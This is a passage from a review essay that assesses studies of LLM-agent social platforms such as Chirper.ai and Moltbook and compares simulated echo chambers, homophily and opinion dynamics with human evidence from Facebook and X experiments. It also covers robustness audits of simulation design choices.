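Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million English posts that 32,000 Chirpers wrote between April 2023 and May 2024. They turned each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and averaged these for each agent. Agents in the same community of the follower network were 1.22 times as similar to each other as random agents were. Chirpers were also 1.91 times as likely to follow a similar agent as a random one, so part of the similarity existed before they connected.

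The similarity between connected agents then rose about sixfold in a year, and it also rose among the 4,805 agents without a backstory. Meanwhile, agents' posts resembled their own backstories less and less. Hashemi and Macy consider this consistent with social influence, although they describe their study as descriptive, not causal.

Another finding suggests a different explanation for the growing similarity between connected agents. A program that detects AI-generated text recognised Chirpers' posts more easily over time, so the style of the whole platform was probably changing. If all agents drift towards the same way of writing, connected agents will become more alike even without influencing each other. Tracking unconnected pairs over the same months would show how much of the rise in similarity came from this shared drift, much as a solo run does in the laboratory.

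To study politics, Hashemi and Macy used GPT-4o mini to label posts that contained political terms. They found 7,185 agents that leaned liberal and 943 that leaned conservative. The table covers the 1,988 agents with at least five political posts and a clear leaning, and 84% of these agents were liberal. The figures for people come from earlier studies of human networks.

| Measure | Chirpers | People |
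|---|---|---|
| Ties inside a political group, compared with chance | 1.23 | 1.40 |
| Ties between groups, compared with chance | 0.34 | 0.53 |
| Assortativity | 0.13 | 0.58 |
| Polarisation score | 0.78 | 0.33–0.42 |

These numbers seem to conflict on whether Chirpers sort themselves by politics. If chance in the first two rows depends only on group size, 74% of random ties would fall inside a group, and about 91% of actual ties did, almost the same share as in Larooij and Törnberg's simulation. But assortativity also accounts for how many ties each group has, and by that measure Chirpers were only slightly more sorted than chance. Both results can hold if liberal agents had most of the ties, so that agents of either leaning mostly followed liberals.

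The high polarisation score also fits this reading. The score, which comes from research on Twitter, rises when the accounts a user follows lean heavily to one side, and this happens easily in a mostly liberal population. Chirper.ai therefore looks more like one large liberal population with a small minority than two hostile camps. Many of the simulated societies in earlier sections ended up in a similar state.

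Opinions about humans were more divided. Hashemi and Macy scored each post about humans as positive (+1), neutral (0) or negative (−1) and averaged the scores for each agent. Most agents had averages near −1 or +1, and popular hashtags included both #SaveHumanity and #KillAllHumans. Some of this split may come from the calculation, because an agent that wrote only one post about humans can score only −1, 0 or +1.

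About 31% of the agents wrote at least one toxic post. Toxic agents were connected to each other slightly more often than chance would predict (assortativity 0.064), but this tendency was weaker than in two human networks measured in an earlier study (0.125 and 0.150). For 80% of the toxic agents, toxic posts received slightly less attention than their other posts, but for the other 20% they received far more.

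### Whether agents on Moltbook become more alike

Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society*, tested whether taking part in Moltbook changes its members. They used about 290,000 posts from the launch to 8 February, leaving out any text that appeared more than 1,000 times. After the first few days, the average embedding of each day's posts barely changed. Individual posts remained very different from one another, and the similarity between a post and its ten closest matches did not increase over time. They conclude that Moltbook has a stable centre but has not collapsed into an echo chamber.

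The stable centre is weak evidence of any social process, because the average of a large sample is always stable. Let s be the typical similarity between two single posts and N the number of posts per day. If posts on both days come from the same unchanging mix, the similarity between the two daily averages should be about:

s / [s + (1 − s)/N]

If the average similarity between individual posts is 0.1, the daily averages for two days with 20 posts each have a similarity of 0.69, compared with 0.999 for two days with 10,000 posts each. Moltbook grew from 19 active agents on 28 January to more than 23,000 on 4 February, so its daily average would have become more stable even if no agent had read another's posts.

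The lasting variety of individual posts is more informative, but the posts differ mainly in topic. A post about cryptocurrency and one about consciousness have different embeddings even if the agents that wrote them would agree on every question, while two posts that take opposite sides on the same question can have similar embeddings. Unlike the laboratory experiments, Li, Li and Zhou did not measure stances on a single question.

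For agents with at least ten posts, they also compared the first half of each agent's posts with the second. The change was modest, and smaller for the most active agents. Agents moved in unrelated directions, and as often away from the platform's average as towards it.

Votes had no visible effect on what agents wrote. Li, Li and Zhou divided each agent's posts into groups of ten and checked whether the next ten were closer to the agent's highest-scoring posts and further from its lowest-scoring ones. The results were almost the same when they shuffled the scores at random. Commenting had no visible effect either. The 20 posts an agent wrote after commenting on a post were, on average, no closer in meaning to that post than the 20 it wrote before.

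To look for leaders, the researchers gave each agent a daily score, which was high if the agent received comments from other high-scoring agents. Only a handful of agents stood out on any day, and they changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 of the 45 received comments, and only one received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent with each other.

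Two-thirds of the questions in this last test went unanswered, so the result may reflect a lack of consensus or just a lack of readers. The test also measured fame rather than opinion, and a population can agree about immigration without agreeing on who its most important members are.

### Community conventions and fading personas

In *MoltNet*, Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) followed 148,335 agents through Moltbook's first month and found more conformity. For each of the 189 submolts with at least 100 posts, they grouped posts by meaning and had a language model judge whether the ten most typical posts in each group followed a shared convention. In 130 submolts (69%), at least one group did.

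This shows that recurring formats existed, but not that newcomers learned them. Agents that run on the same model or copy the same template can write alike from their first post, and 30% of post titles in the data appeared three times or more. A submolt can also have a typical format without a typical subject. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 92.5% of the 863 submolts with at least ten posts covered nearly every topic, and that the travel submolt had no posts about travel.

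The best evidence that agents defend conventions comes from their complaints about spam. More than half of all posts in the *MoltNet* data, almost 600,000, were automated commands for creating a crypto token. In submolts unrelated to crypto, Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing these commands, of which 305 were complaints. Some of the complaints came from submolts the spam had not reached. There were very few complaints compared with the amount of spam, which may be why Zerhoudi and colleagues found no evidence of agents enforcing norms.

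Agents' personas had little influence on what they wrote on Moltbook. Feng and colleagues measured how similar each post was to its author's persona, then set a threshold that 5% of random pairings of posts and personas exceeded. Only 5.8% of the real posts exceeded it, so posts were hardly closer to their own author's persona than to another agent's. For comments, the share was 11%. Among agents active for at least a week, average similarity to the persona fell from 0.509 on the first day to 0.476 on the seventh. Agents in laboratory studies also drift away from their assigned roles. Feng and colleagues did not measure whether the Moltbook agents were drifting towards a common position.

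They attribute part of the drift to social rewards. After an agent's most upvoted post, the similarity between its posts and its persona fell from 0.345 to 0.256 on average. But similarity was already falling over time, so later posts would probably score lower regardless of votes. Li, Li and Zhou accounted for such a trend in their shuffled-votes test and found no effect of votes on content.

### Many comments, few conversations

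In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, De Marzo, Marin and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook. As on human platforms, a few members produce most of the activity, a few posts become very popular, and interest in a post fades with time. Unlike on human platforms, upvotes grow more slowly than the size of the discussion.

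These statistics don't show whether agents talk to each other. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments with published figures for human platforms.

| Measure | Moltbook | Human platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Interactions that the other side returns | 3.3% | 22–60% |
| Discussions that the author of the post joins | 8.6% | 30–40% (Reddit) |
| Downvotes as a share of votes on posts | 0.6% | 10–20% (Reddit) |

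About 60% of posts received no comments. Among those that did, half got the first one within 55 seconds, and in 85.6% of discussions no comment received a reply. Of the agents with at least five actions, 92.7% had stopped acting before the last two days of the 40-day study.

A classifier trained on human arguments found no argumentative connection in 64.6% of the message pairs it compared. The reply supported the earlier message in 34% of pairs and contradicted it in only 0.01%. The classifier may miss mild disagreement, but *The Moltbook Files* (Brach, Beltoft and colleagues, 2026) also reports little hostility. It rated 66.6% of posts as neutral and 19.5% as positive, and found anger to be the main emotion in only 63 of more than 200,000 posts. Agents on Moltbook therefore rarely meet objections, much as in an echo chamber, although this could come from the models' polite manner without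 any sorting by opinion.

Moltbook changed its instruction files six times during the study, so Zerhoudi and colleagues could compare agents' behavior before and after the changes. Strict limits took effect immediately. When new agents were limited to 20 comments on their first day, their average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0. Agents ignored general advice, such as to upvote good posts, until Moltbook made it a step in the checklist.

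Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the patterns that persisted through all six changes to the models, including the uniform vocabulary and agents' absence from discussions of their own posts. The attribution is doubtful for the agents' absence, because the checklist first included an instruction to prioritise replies to their own posts around 1 March, and the data include only four days after the researchers' cutoff for that change.

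### How much of the activity is human

Ning Li estimated the human share from the timing of posts. An agent that only follows its checklist should post at fairly regular intervals, while one whose owner sometimes tells it to post should post irregularly. Li measured irregularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals divided by their mean. Intervals of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours give 0.18, while intervals of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same mean but give 1.30.

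Ning Li classifies agents with a coefficient below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts in two weeks, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced, and the rest were in between. None of the six phenomena that made Moltbook famous, such as a crustacean-themed religion and manifestos against humanity, started with a clearly autonomous agent.

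The main check on this method uses a 44-hour shutdown in early February, after which owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. This fits the idea that attentive owners reconnected first. But Ning Li also reports that the autonomous share rose to 47.9% in the following days because automatic agents needed no reconnecting and returned before the owners did, which contradicts the first explanation.

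The shutdown could also distort the measure. An agent that posts exactly every four hours, with 20 such intervals and one 44-hour gap while the site is down, would have a coefficient of 1.44 if the calculation includes the gap, and so would count as human-influenced. The autonomous shares for shorter periods don't show whether this happened, because they vary widely, from 9.2% for 30 January to 2 February to 39.3% for 7 to 10 February.

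Scripts can also produce irregular timing. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 99 of the 100 most active agents that were still posting at the end of their study were irregular, often acting several times within a second, which they take as a sign of automation. Ning Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of all comments in his data, nearly all on one day and apparently by script. The 54.8% is therefore best read as the share of agents that did not simply follow a schedule. It does not measure how many posts people wrote or requested.

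### Why Moltbook differs from controlled groups

The lack of real exchanges is the best-supported explanation. In a typical experiment, every agent reads its neighbours' arguments about the same question in every round, whereas most agents on Moltbook never receive a reply to a comment. In a laboratory test by Yang, the opinions of Claude agents arranged in a ring kept a spread of 6.9 points when each agent heard only its neighbours, compared with 0.2 when every agent heard all the others. Both groups used the same model, so sparse contact alone can preserve differences.

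Still, Li, Li and Zhou found no influence even from posts that agents had commented on. A lack of memory may be the reason, because an agent that forgets a post can't be influenced by it later. But sources disagree on whether Moltbook's agents have lasting memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have none between sessions, while Li, Li and Zhou list memory as one of the platform's features. Chirpers remember their past actions, and connected Chirpers grew more alike, but the two platforms differ in too many other ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of memory.

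Differences between the underlying models could also keep posts varied, although mixing models did little to widen the range of meanings in laboratory conversations. The Moltbook data are insufficient to test this because only 1.5% of agents name their model in their profile, and 89% of those name Claude.

If owners' instructions were the main source of variety, agents that post at regular times, and are presumably steered less, should produce much more uniform posts. Ning Li measured how much each agent's posts differ from one another, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. Irregular agents scored 0.991 and regular ones 0.982, so steering seems to add very little variety within an agent's posts. However, timing is a doubtful measure of steering, and the comparison doesn't show whether owners make agents differ from each other.

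Turnover may matter as much as any of these factors. A laboratory group keeps the same members throughout, while new agents with fresh personas constantly replace those on Moltbook. Even if each agent slowly drifted towards a default opinion, the platform could stay diverse because few agents remain long enough to reach it.

Only the effect of Moltbook's own instructions is clear in the data, because they changed on known dates while the rest of the platform stayed much the same. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026), a study of how emotional tone spreads on Moltbook, recommends controlled simulations that vary the prompts, models, memory and rules of interaction. These could separate the other causes, but they would also need to track stances on a fixed question over time, which none of the Moltbook studies has done.

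## How simulated opinion dynamics compare with those of people

Simulated users form communities with similar users, as people do, and their average responses often move in the same direction as people's. But in most comparisons they sort themselves by politics more strongly than people do and differ less from one another. They are also poor at predicting how a particular person will change their mind.

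### How common echo chambers are among people

Researchers disagree about how much people themselves live in echo chambers. Those who map networks of follows and reposts often find separate like-minded communities, while those who look at everything people read and watch tend to find a wider mix of views. Both findings can be true of the same person, who may follow mostly like-minded accounts on one platform and hear opposing views on television. Diaz Ruiz (2026), in *Echo chamber dynamics on social media*, attributes the mixed results partly to the echo chamber being too complex an idea to reduce to a single testable claim.

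The most complete measurement covers all US adults active on Facebook in the summer of 2020. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, used a Facebook program that estimates each user's politics on a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right). They rated pages and groups by the average score of their audience, and counted friends, pages and groups scoring between 0.4 and 0.6 as having no clear leaning. The median user got 50.4% of what they saw from like-minded sources and 14.7% from sources with the opposite leaning.

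Whether this amounts to an echo chamber depends on the threshold. About half of users got most of their content from their own side, but only 20.6% got more than three quarters of it there. On a platform with 231 million monthly users in the US, that is about 48 million people. The figures classify content by who posted it, so a like-minded friend's holiday photos count too. For the median user, political posts made up 6.9% of the feed.

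### What happens when a feed changes

Nyhan and colleagues then tested whether seeing less like-minded content would change people's opinions. The team included Meta researchers, but the company could not block the results. From 24 September to 23 December 2020, around the presidential election, Facebook moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of a random half of the participants. The analysis covers 23,377 users who also answered surveys. The last row of the table shows the result of the E-I formula for views instead of ties, leaving out sources with no clear leaning.

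| Average share of views | Ordinary feed | Changed feed |
|---|---|---|
| Like-minded sources | 53.7% | 36.2% |
| Sources on the other side | 20.7% | 27.9% |
| No clear leaning | 25.6% | 35.9% |
| E-I index of views | −0.44 | −0.13 |

The feeds became much more balanced, but the users' attitudes did not measurably change. The experiment was large enough to rule out effects above about 0.12 standard deviations on all eight survey outcomes, which included dislike of the other party, ideological extremity and belief in false claims. Users also resisted the change a little. They saw fewer like-minded posts but reacted to a larger share of them.

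Three months may be too short to undo years of earlier use, and persuasion is especially hard during a presidential campaign. For ethical reasons, the researchers only reduced like-minded content, so the experiment does not show whether adding more of it would polarise people.

In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 4,965 US users to X's algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect, which suggests that the result of changing feeds can depend on which feed people start with. Neither switch changed party loyalty or dislike of the other party.

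Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in whom people follow. The algorithm promoted conservative content, users who saw it began to follow conservative activists, and they kept following those accounts after the algorithm was turned off. Larooij and Törnberg's simulated platform has a similar feedback loop, in which the posts users see and share lead them to new accounts. The shift in opinions was measured in about 1,200 people who had chosen not to use X's default feed, so it may not hold for typical users.

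These effects are much smaller than those in most simulations. Variance in opinion among Fadel and colleagues' agents fell by between 70% and 86% in ten rounds of discussion. Nobody knows how many days a round corresponds to, but the agents read only about the disputed question, whereas a Facebook user who sees 267 posts a day, the average for participants with an ordinary feed, would see about 18 on politics at the median rate.

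### Whom agents choose as friends

In human social networks, most people typically have few contacts and a few have many, and two friends of the same person are often friends with each other. In *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily*, Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models reproduce these patterns. They created 50 fictional Americans, each with a gender, age, ethnicity, religion and party sampled from population data, and had six models decide who would be friends with whom.

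When a language model generated a whole friendship network at once, the network had unrealistically few friendships and too many separate groups. The networks were more realistic when the model played one person at a time and picked friends from a list of the others. They improved further in one respect when the list also showed the friendships formed so far, because a few people then became much more popular than the rest. The networks from this last method were closer to eight real friendship networks than those of the best classical model, but they varied less from one another than the real ones did.

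The simulated friendships divided more sharply by party than those of people. The table shows results for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model whose networks had the most realistic structure. The figures for people come from two earlier studies of Twitter.

| Measure | Agents see only the list of people | Agents also see existing friendships | Twitter users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-party ties, compared with chance | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.53 |
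| Share of ties that cross party lines | 9% | 17% | 24% |
| Polarisation score | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.33–0.42 |

I estimated the second row from the ratios Chang and colleagues report for ties within and between parties. The polarisation score is the same measure that reached 0.78 on Chirper.ai. The other five models divided the population even more strongly, and with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B nobody had a friend in the other party.

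The Twitter users in the first two rows followed politicians, so they were probably more partisan than most, and face-to-face networks are more mixed than Twitter networks. The gap between simulated and human networks would therefore probably be wider if the comparison used typical friendships.

Political sorting persisted when the researchers shuffled the personas so that party no longer correlated with religion or ethnicity. When asked to explain each choice of friend, the model mentioned politics 87% of the time and religion 43%. Giving the personas hobbies did not reduce the sorting, because the model invented the hobbies along party lines. "Social justice" appeared among the interests of 62.5% of Democratic personas and 0.2% of Republican personas. The models' networks seemed less sorted by ethnicity and religion than real networks are.

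In *Artificial intelligence chatbots mimic human collective behaviour*, He, Wallis and colleagues (2024) draw a more favourable conclusion from a much larger population. In an online society of 33,299 chatbots, communities formed over time around a shared language and, among the 17,746 chatbots that mainly used English, around similar content. The researchers conclude that artificial societies could help social scientists study collective as well as individual behaviour.

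This shows that homophily appears without anyone programming it in, but not that it has the same strength or cause as in people. Shared language is an obvious reason for chatbots that post in Japanese to connect with each other. Among those that post in English, similar chatbots may have connected, or connected chatbots may have become similar. The first author works for a company called Artificial Societies, which probably has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

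### Following the crowd

Agents also differ from people in how they respond to others' opinions. In 2013, Lev Muchnik and others tested the herd effect, the tendency to follow a group without independent thought, by giving comments on a news site a random first vote. An early upvote raised a comment's final score by about a quarter on average, while readers tended to correct an early downvote. *OASIS* (2024) repeated the test with agents in its simulator, which can run up to a million of them on copies of X or Reddit. The agents followed the early votes more than people had.

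*Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (Proma, Druckman and colleagues, 2026) compared individual agents with individual people. It started from an experiment in which 341 people rated their belief in statements about immigration or about oil and fuel, from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). They then saw other participants' ratings, could revise their own, and finally chose whom to follow. Each person completed three rounds, giving 1,023 cases.

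For each participant, the researchers created an agent with the same demographics and Big Five personality traits and showed it exactly what that person had seen. They used twelve open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and gpt-oss families, with 1.7 to 120 billion parameters.

The agents' starting opinions often differed from those of the people they were imitating. People's average rating was 2.25. The six models that answer directly averaged 2.55, and the six reasoning models, which work through a question before answering, averaged 1.45. Two thirds of the statements were false, so the reasoning models may have recognised more of the falsehoods. This resembles the agents' tendency to move towards the truth in Chuang and colleagues' simulations. Llama 3.3 70B matched individuals best, but its correlation with the people it was imitating was only 0.31.

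The reasoning models' ratings varied more than people's (a standard deviation of 1.50 against 1.25), while the other models' ratings varied less (1.09).

Proma and colleagues measured social influence by correlating the difference between the average rating a participant saw and the participant's own first rating with how far the participant then changed their rating. A value of 0 means the others' ratings did not predict the change. People scored about 0.32. Eleven of the twelve models scored higher. Eight of these scored clearly higher, most of them between 0.44 and 0.55. The other model, Qwen3 4B, scored close to zero.

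This measure can be high even when the agents don't influence each other. Suppose an agent ignores the others and gives a second rating at random from the same spread as the first, while the others' average always lies near the middle. If it first answered 4, its second answer will usually be lower, and if it first answered 0, it will usually be higher. The agent therefore seems to move towards the others, and the correlation is about 0.7. The agents did see their earlier rating and their reason for it when they revised, which should limit such random changes. But the researchers ran them at a temperature of 1.2 to get more varied answers, which makes random changes more likely, and they did not include a run where agents revised alone to measure these changes.

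The finding still agrees with the earlier test in *OASIS*. A strong response to others would help explain why simulated groups converge so quickly. The finding may not apply to every current model, since some newer models in Yang's experiments responded much less to others than the rest.

### When agents seem less selective than people

In the last stage of the experiment, Proma and colleagues measured how far the peers that participants chose to follow were from the participants' own first ratings. A smaller distance means stronger homophily. The average distance was 0.95 for people and larger for seven of the nine models tested, reaching 1.60 for Llama 3.2 3B. The researchers conclude that agents choose peers by similarity less than people do.

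The difference was statistically clear for only five of the seven models. Agents on Llama 3 70B chose peers at almost the same distance from their own view as people did, while agents on Llama 3 8B chose closer peers than people did, with a distance of 0.86.

Some of the extra distance probably comes from the agents' starting opinions. The reasoning models gave 0 more often than any other rating, while people's ratings centred around 2. If a participant has to follow two of four candidates whose ratings of a statement are 2, 2, 3 and 4, a person who rated it 2 can follow the two who agree, for a distance of 0. An agent that rated it 0 can't get below 2, however much it prefers similar peers. Comparing each agent's choice with random picks from the same candidates would correct for this.

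The result seems to contradict Chang and colleagues, whose agents were far too selective, but the two experiments posed different tasks. In the friendship networks, the model was given a short list of labels for each person, including their party. In the belief experiment, it was given a rating of a single statement and a short reason. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents also chose from labels and sorted themselves most strongly by politics. Language models' choice of connections seems to depend strongly on a shared party label and only weakly on similar ratings of one statement.

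The studies also use different human baselines. Chang and colleagues compared fictional Americans with Twitter users, who choose from millions of accounts and know much more about them than their party. Proma and colleagues compared each agent with a person who had seen the same information, which is a fairer test of how agents choose. Giving agents and people the same list of candidates, once with party labels and once without, would show how much the labels affect their choices.

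Designers of simulated societies can therefore produce too much or too little sorting, depending on what they let agents know about each other. Most of the simulations that produced the strongest echo chambers gave their agents explicit political identities.

### Agents modelled on an Italian election

Comparisons of whole platforms are harder because many parts of a simulation can go wrong at once. In *Simulating Online Social Media Conversations on Controversial Topics Using AI Agents*, Composta, Fontana and colleagues (2026) based their agents on Italian Twitter users who had posted about the 2022 general election. Each of the 100 agents had a political coalition, activity level and typical toxicity drawn from the data. The agents discussed immigration, nuclear energy, civil rights and a benefit for people in poverty over 21 simulated days. They ran on versions of Llama 2 70B and Llama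 3.2 3B without the usual safety restrictions.

The researchers varied the model, the feed and the starting network, and ran each combination ten times. The starting network either had no ties or linked everyone to everyone. For each run, they correlated the agents' replies with the real ones, first within the four coalitions and then across the twelve ordered pairs of different coalitions. They did the same for the toxicity of the replies.

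| What they compared | Values per run | Runs without a significant correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Replies within a coalition | 4 | 91% |
| Replies between coalitions | 12 | 66% |
| Toxicity within a coalition | 4 | 98% |
| Toxicity between coalitions | 12 | 97% |

For replies within coalitions, the median correlation between the simulations and the human data was 0.85 in the best setup. With only four values, a correlation has to exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant, so even a good match would usually fail the test. The share of replies between coalitions is more informative because it has twelve values, so a correlation of 0.58 is enough for significance. The median correlations for that measure were below this, ranging from 0.17 to 0.4.

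The match within coalitions may also result partly from their sizes, which the researchers copied from the data. If one coalition has 35% of the users and another 15%, agents that reply to random posts will direct about 35% of the larger coalition's replies to its own members and about 15% of the smaller one's. Real users would probably also reply more within the larger coalition, so the simulated and real figures could agree even if the agents had no preference for their own side.

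Composta and colleagues report that their agents formed connections and a realistic network structure, but that the agents' tone was less varied than that of real users and leaned towards neutral. The agents' toxicity varied little even though each prompt specified the level of conflict the post should reflect. Real users were about equally toxic towards their own side in all four coalitions, whereas the agents' toxicity towards their own side differed widely between coalitions. Some of Nudo and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were more toxic than people.

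The agents' opinions on most topics drifted towards neutral with both models, both feeds and both starting networks. Composta and colleagues found broadly similar trends in the Friedkin-Johnsen model, except that the agents' opinions moved in sudden jumps, partly because the agents could choose among only five positions. The researchers had no data on how the real users' opinions changed during the campaign, so the comparison leaves open whether the agents or the Friedkin-Johnsen model behaved like Italian voters.

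### A check against 120 people

Some of the best agreement between agents and people comes from a simpler setting. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents as Social Scientists*, built S-Researcher, a platform that designs a simulation from a research question, runs it and writes a report. For one of the platform's findings, they ran the same experiment with 120 people.

The experiment was a public goods game, in which four players each have ten tokens and decide how many to put into a common pot. The experimenters multiply the pot by 1.6 to benefit the whole group. One player, the leader, contributes first and puts in 2, 5 or 8 tokens, either by choice or because the rules force that amount. The others see both the amount and whether the leader had a choice. In each of the six resulting conditions, 100 agents played as followers.

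Across the six conditions, the agents' average contributions correlated with people's at 0.915. Both gave more when the leader gave more, and also when the leader had no choice. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that followers hold a low contribution against a leader who chose it freely.

Agents and people decided differently despite the high correlation. The leader's amount had a larger effect on agents (0.794) than on people (0.491), while the leader having no choice had a smaller effect on agents (0.104) than on people (0.251). If these effects are standardised and add up, agents that ignored the leader's lack of choice would still correlate with people's decisions at about 0.89. The correlation is therefore a weak test of whether agents think about the leader's motives, which is the part of the decision they handled worst.

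Agents' responses also varied 20 to 300 times less than people's, according to Wang, Li and colleagues. This could be acceptable to someone interested only in the average contribution, but the researchers recommend using people wherever differences between individuals matter.

### The same pattern from different causes

S-Researcher also simulated how culture spreads. A hundred agents on a ten-by-ten grid began with random tastes in music, food, fashion, politics and leisure, and interacted with their neighbours for 100 rounds. Neighbours grew more alike, and the share of very similar pairs rose from 12% to 50%, but about 65 distinct cultures remained. Robert Axelrod's classical model of cultural dissemination predicts this combination of local agreement and lasting global differences.

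Wang, Li and colleagues write that the pattern came from the language model's reasoning and not from fixed rules. But their program supplied the homophily by giving similar neighbours a higher chance of interacting, which is the main rule in Axelrod's model. The language model decided what happened in each interaction. They also compared the outcome with a theory, so the agreement is weak evidence of how tastes spread among people.

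Larooij and Törnberg point out an old problem with agent-based models, which can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern but never that it is necessary, because several mechanisms can produce the same pattern. For example, two populations could each have half their members for a policy and half against, with 80% of ties joining people who agree. In the first, everyone has a fixed opinion and picks contacts who share it. In the second, the ties are fixed and people gradually adopt the opinion of those around them. Both have an E-I index of −0.6. If a platform replaces half of everyone's like-minded contacts with opponents, nobody in the first population changes their mind, but many people in the second do.

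Comparing how individuals change can tell such populations apart, and simulations do worst on this comparison. Gu and colleagues' simulations nearly reproduced the overall separation of the vaccine network, but the agents predicted a user's new stance little better than chance. Another S-Researcher simulation, of how teachers divide their attention in class, correctly ranked pupils' ability to express themselves as the most important factor. But only 1.8% of pupils who received little attention in the simulation later received a lot, compared with 16.6% in a survey of Chinese schools.

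The Facebook experiment on people fits the first population better than the second. Users' feeds became far more balanced, but their opinions did not change. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see online may reflect who they already are more than it shapes their views. A simulation whose agents persuade one another could produce the same like-minded feeds but would wrongly predict that balancing them changes people's minds.

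## What a simulation can be used as evidence for

A simulated society can behave like a human one for the wrong reason. Its results can also depend on details that have no counterpart among people, such as whether a persona is written as a paragraph or a list. Researchers therefore disagree about how much they can conclude from these simulations. Defenders expect them to supply some of the data that social scientists now collect from people, while critics doubt that language models improve on older agent-based models.

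### Small changes in the design

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, looked for design choices that change the strength of an echo chamber. They simulated 100 GPT-5.2 agents with fixed stances on the regulation of advanced AI. In each of 15 rounds, an agent had a 30% chance of becoming active, in which case it saw recent posts from its neighbours and could post, repost, reply or do nothing. Because stances were fixed, the researchers measured who interacted with whom, using assortativity, which is 0 for random mixing and 1 for complete sorting. They ran every version 30 times.

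Three starting networks gave each agent the same number of links but differed slightly in homophily. Their final assortativity was 0.142, 0.247 and 0.287. Lengthening the feed from five posts to ten raised assortativity from 0.247 to 0.277. Neither extending the agents' memory from two rounds to four nor making more agents active had a significant effect.

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, then extended the tests with a stricter comparison of four models, using matched random seeds and correcting for the number of comparisons. They also varied whether the same persona was written as prose or as bullet points, which should not matter. The table shows how far each change moved the final assortativity (n.s. = not statistically significant).

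| Change | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 0.194 | 0.002 (n.s.) | 0.035 | 0.023 (n.s.) |
| Share of agents active | 0.068 | 0.103 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| Length of memory | 0.009 (n.s.) | 0.063 | 0.080 | 0.092 |
| Length of feed | 0.001 (n.s.) | 0.010 (n.s.) | 0.015 | 0.008 (n.s.) |

Some of the earlier findings did not hold up. On GPT-5.2, the share of active agents now made a difference, but feed length made almost none. The earlier feed-length result may have been due to chance, since the team had not corrected for the number of tests. Memory length, which had seemed unimportant, mattered on the other three models.

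The persona's layout had the largest effect of all on GPT-5.2. In matched runs, agents with prose and bullet-point personas chose the same type of action 99.7% of the time, but the same target only 55.1% of the time. Prose personas made agents interact more with the other side and lowered assortativity by 0.194, more than the 0.145 difference between the least and most homophilous networks in the first set of experiments.

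The layout mattered even more in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or defect. Both get 3 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player nothing. Over ten rounds, two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98.2% of the time when a paragraph described them as strategic players, and 23.0% of the time when a bullet list did. The first set of runs gave almost the same gap, 76 points. It was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but only about 1 for DeepSeek-V3.2. (The follow-up reports 7.7 for DeepSeek, the largest gap between any two of three layouts.)

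When GPT-5.2 played against simple programs with fixed strategies, the layout changed its cooperation by only 27 points on average. Two agents that react to each other can turn a small difference into a large one, probably because one defection leads to another. DeepSeek's agents were the exception, as they were less sensitive to the layout when they played each other. Researchers therefore cannot tell from a test on single agents how much a detail will matter in a whole society.

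### Matching the claim to the checks

Ye and colleagues argue that a claim should be no stronger than the checks behind it, and they distinguish three levels, illustrated by the examples in the table.

| Level of claim | Example | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory | Echo chambers might form even without a recommendation algorithm | More than one prompt, random seed and model |
| Mechanism | Homophily causes the echo chamber | Also vary personas, memory, rules of interaction, network and measurement |
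| Policy | A different feed would reduce polarisation on a real platform | The most demanding audit, because readers may take the result as a prediction |

The TRAILS audit scheme lists what to vary, including parts of the simulated system, such as the model, the feed and the network, and the way the program presents that system to the model, such as the order of the instructions or the format of the memory. Before running anything, the researcher decides which changes are relevant to the theory and what results would mean the claim still holds. If an echo chamber appears only in homophilous networks, the claim is limited to such networks, but if it appears only when the personas are written as bullet lists, the finding is about the software.

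These conclusions still depend on judgement. Ye and colleagues say that the least homophilous network had no echo chamber because only 46% of interactions were between agents on the same side, compared with 54% in the other two. But half is the wrong benchmark when there are three groups (for, against and neutral). If both of their measures use these groups, the assortativity figures imply that random mixing would put about 37% of interactions inside a group, so all three networks were more sorted than they would be by chance.

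Ye and colleagues argue that simulations should be audited even though other scientific methods are sensitive to details too, because other fields have developed routine checks for that sensitivity. Auditing every choice takes a lot of resources, but they say an exploratory claim needs only a light audit. They accept a more basic limit, that an audit cannot show that a result is true of people, because models trained on similar text may all agree on something false.

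### Repeating a published echo chamber

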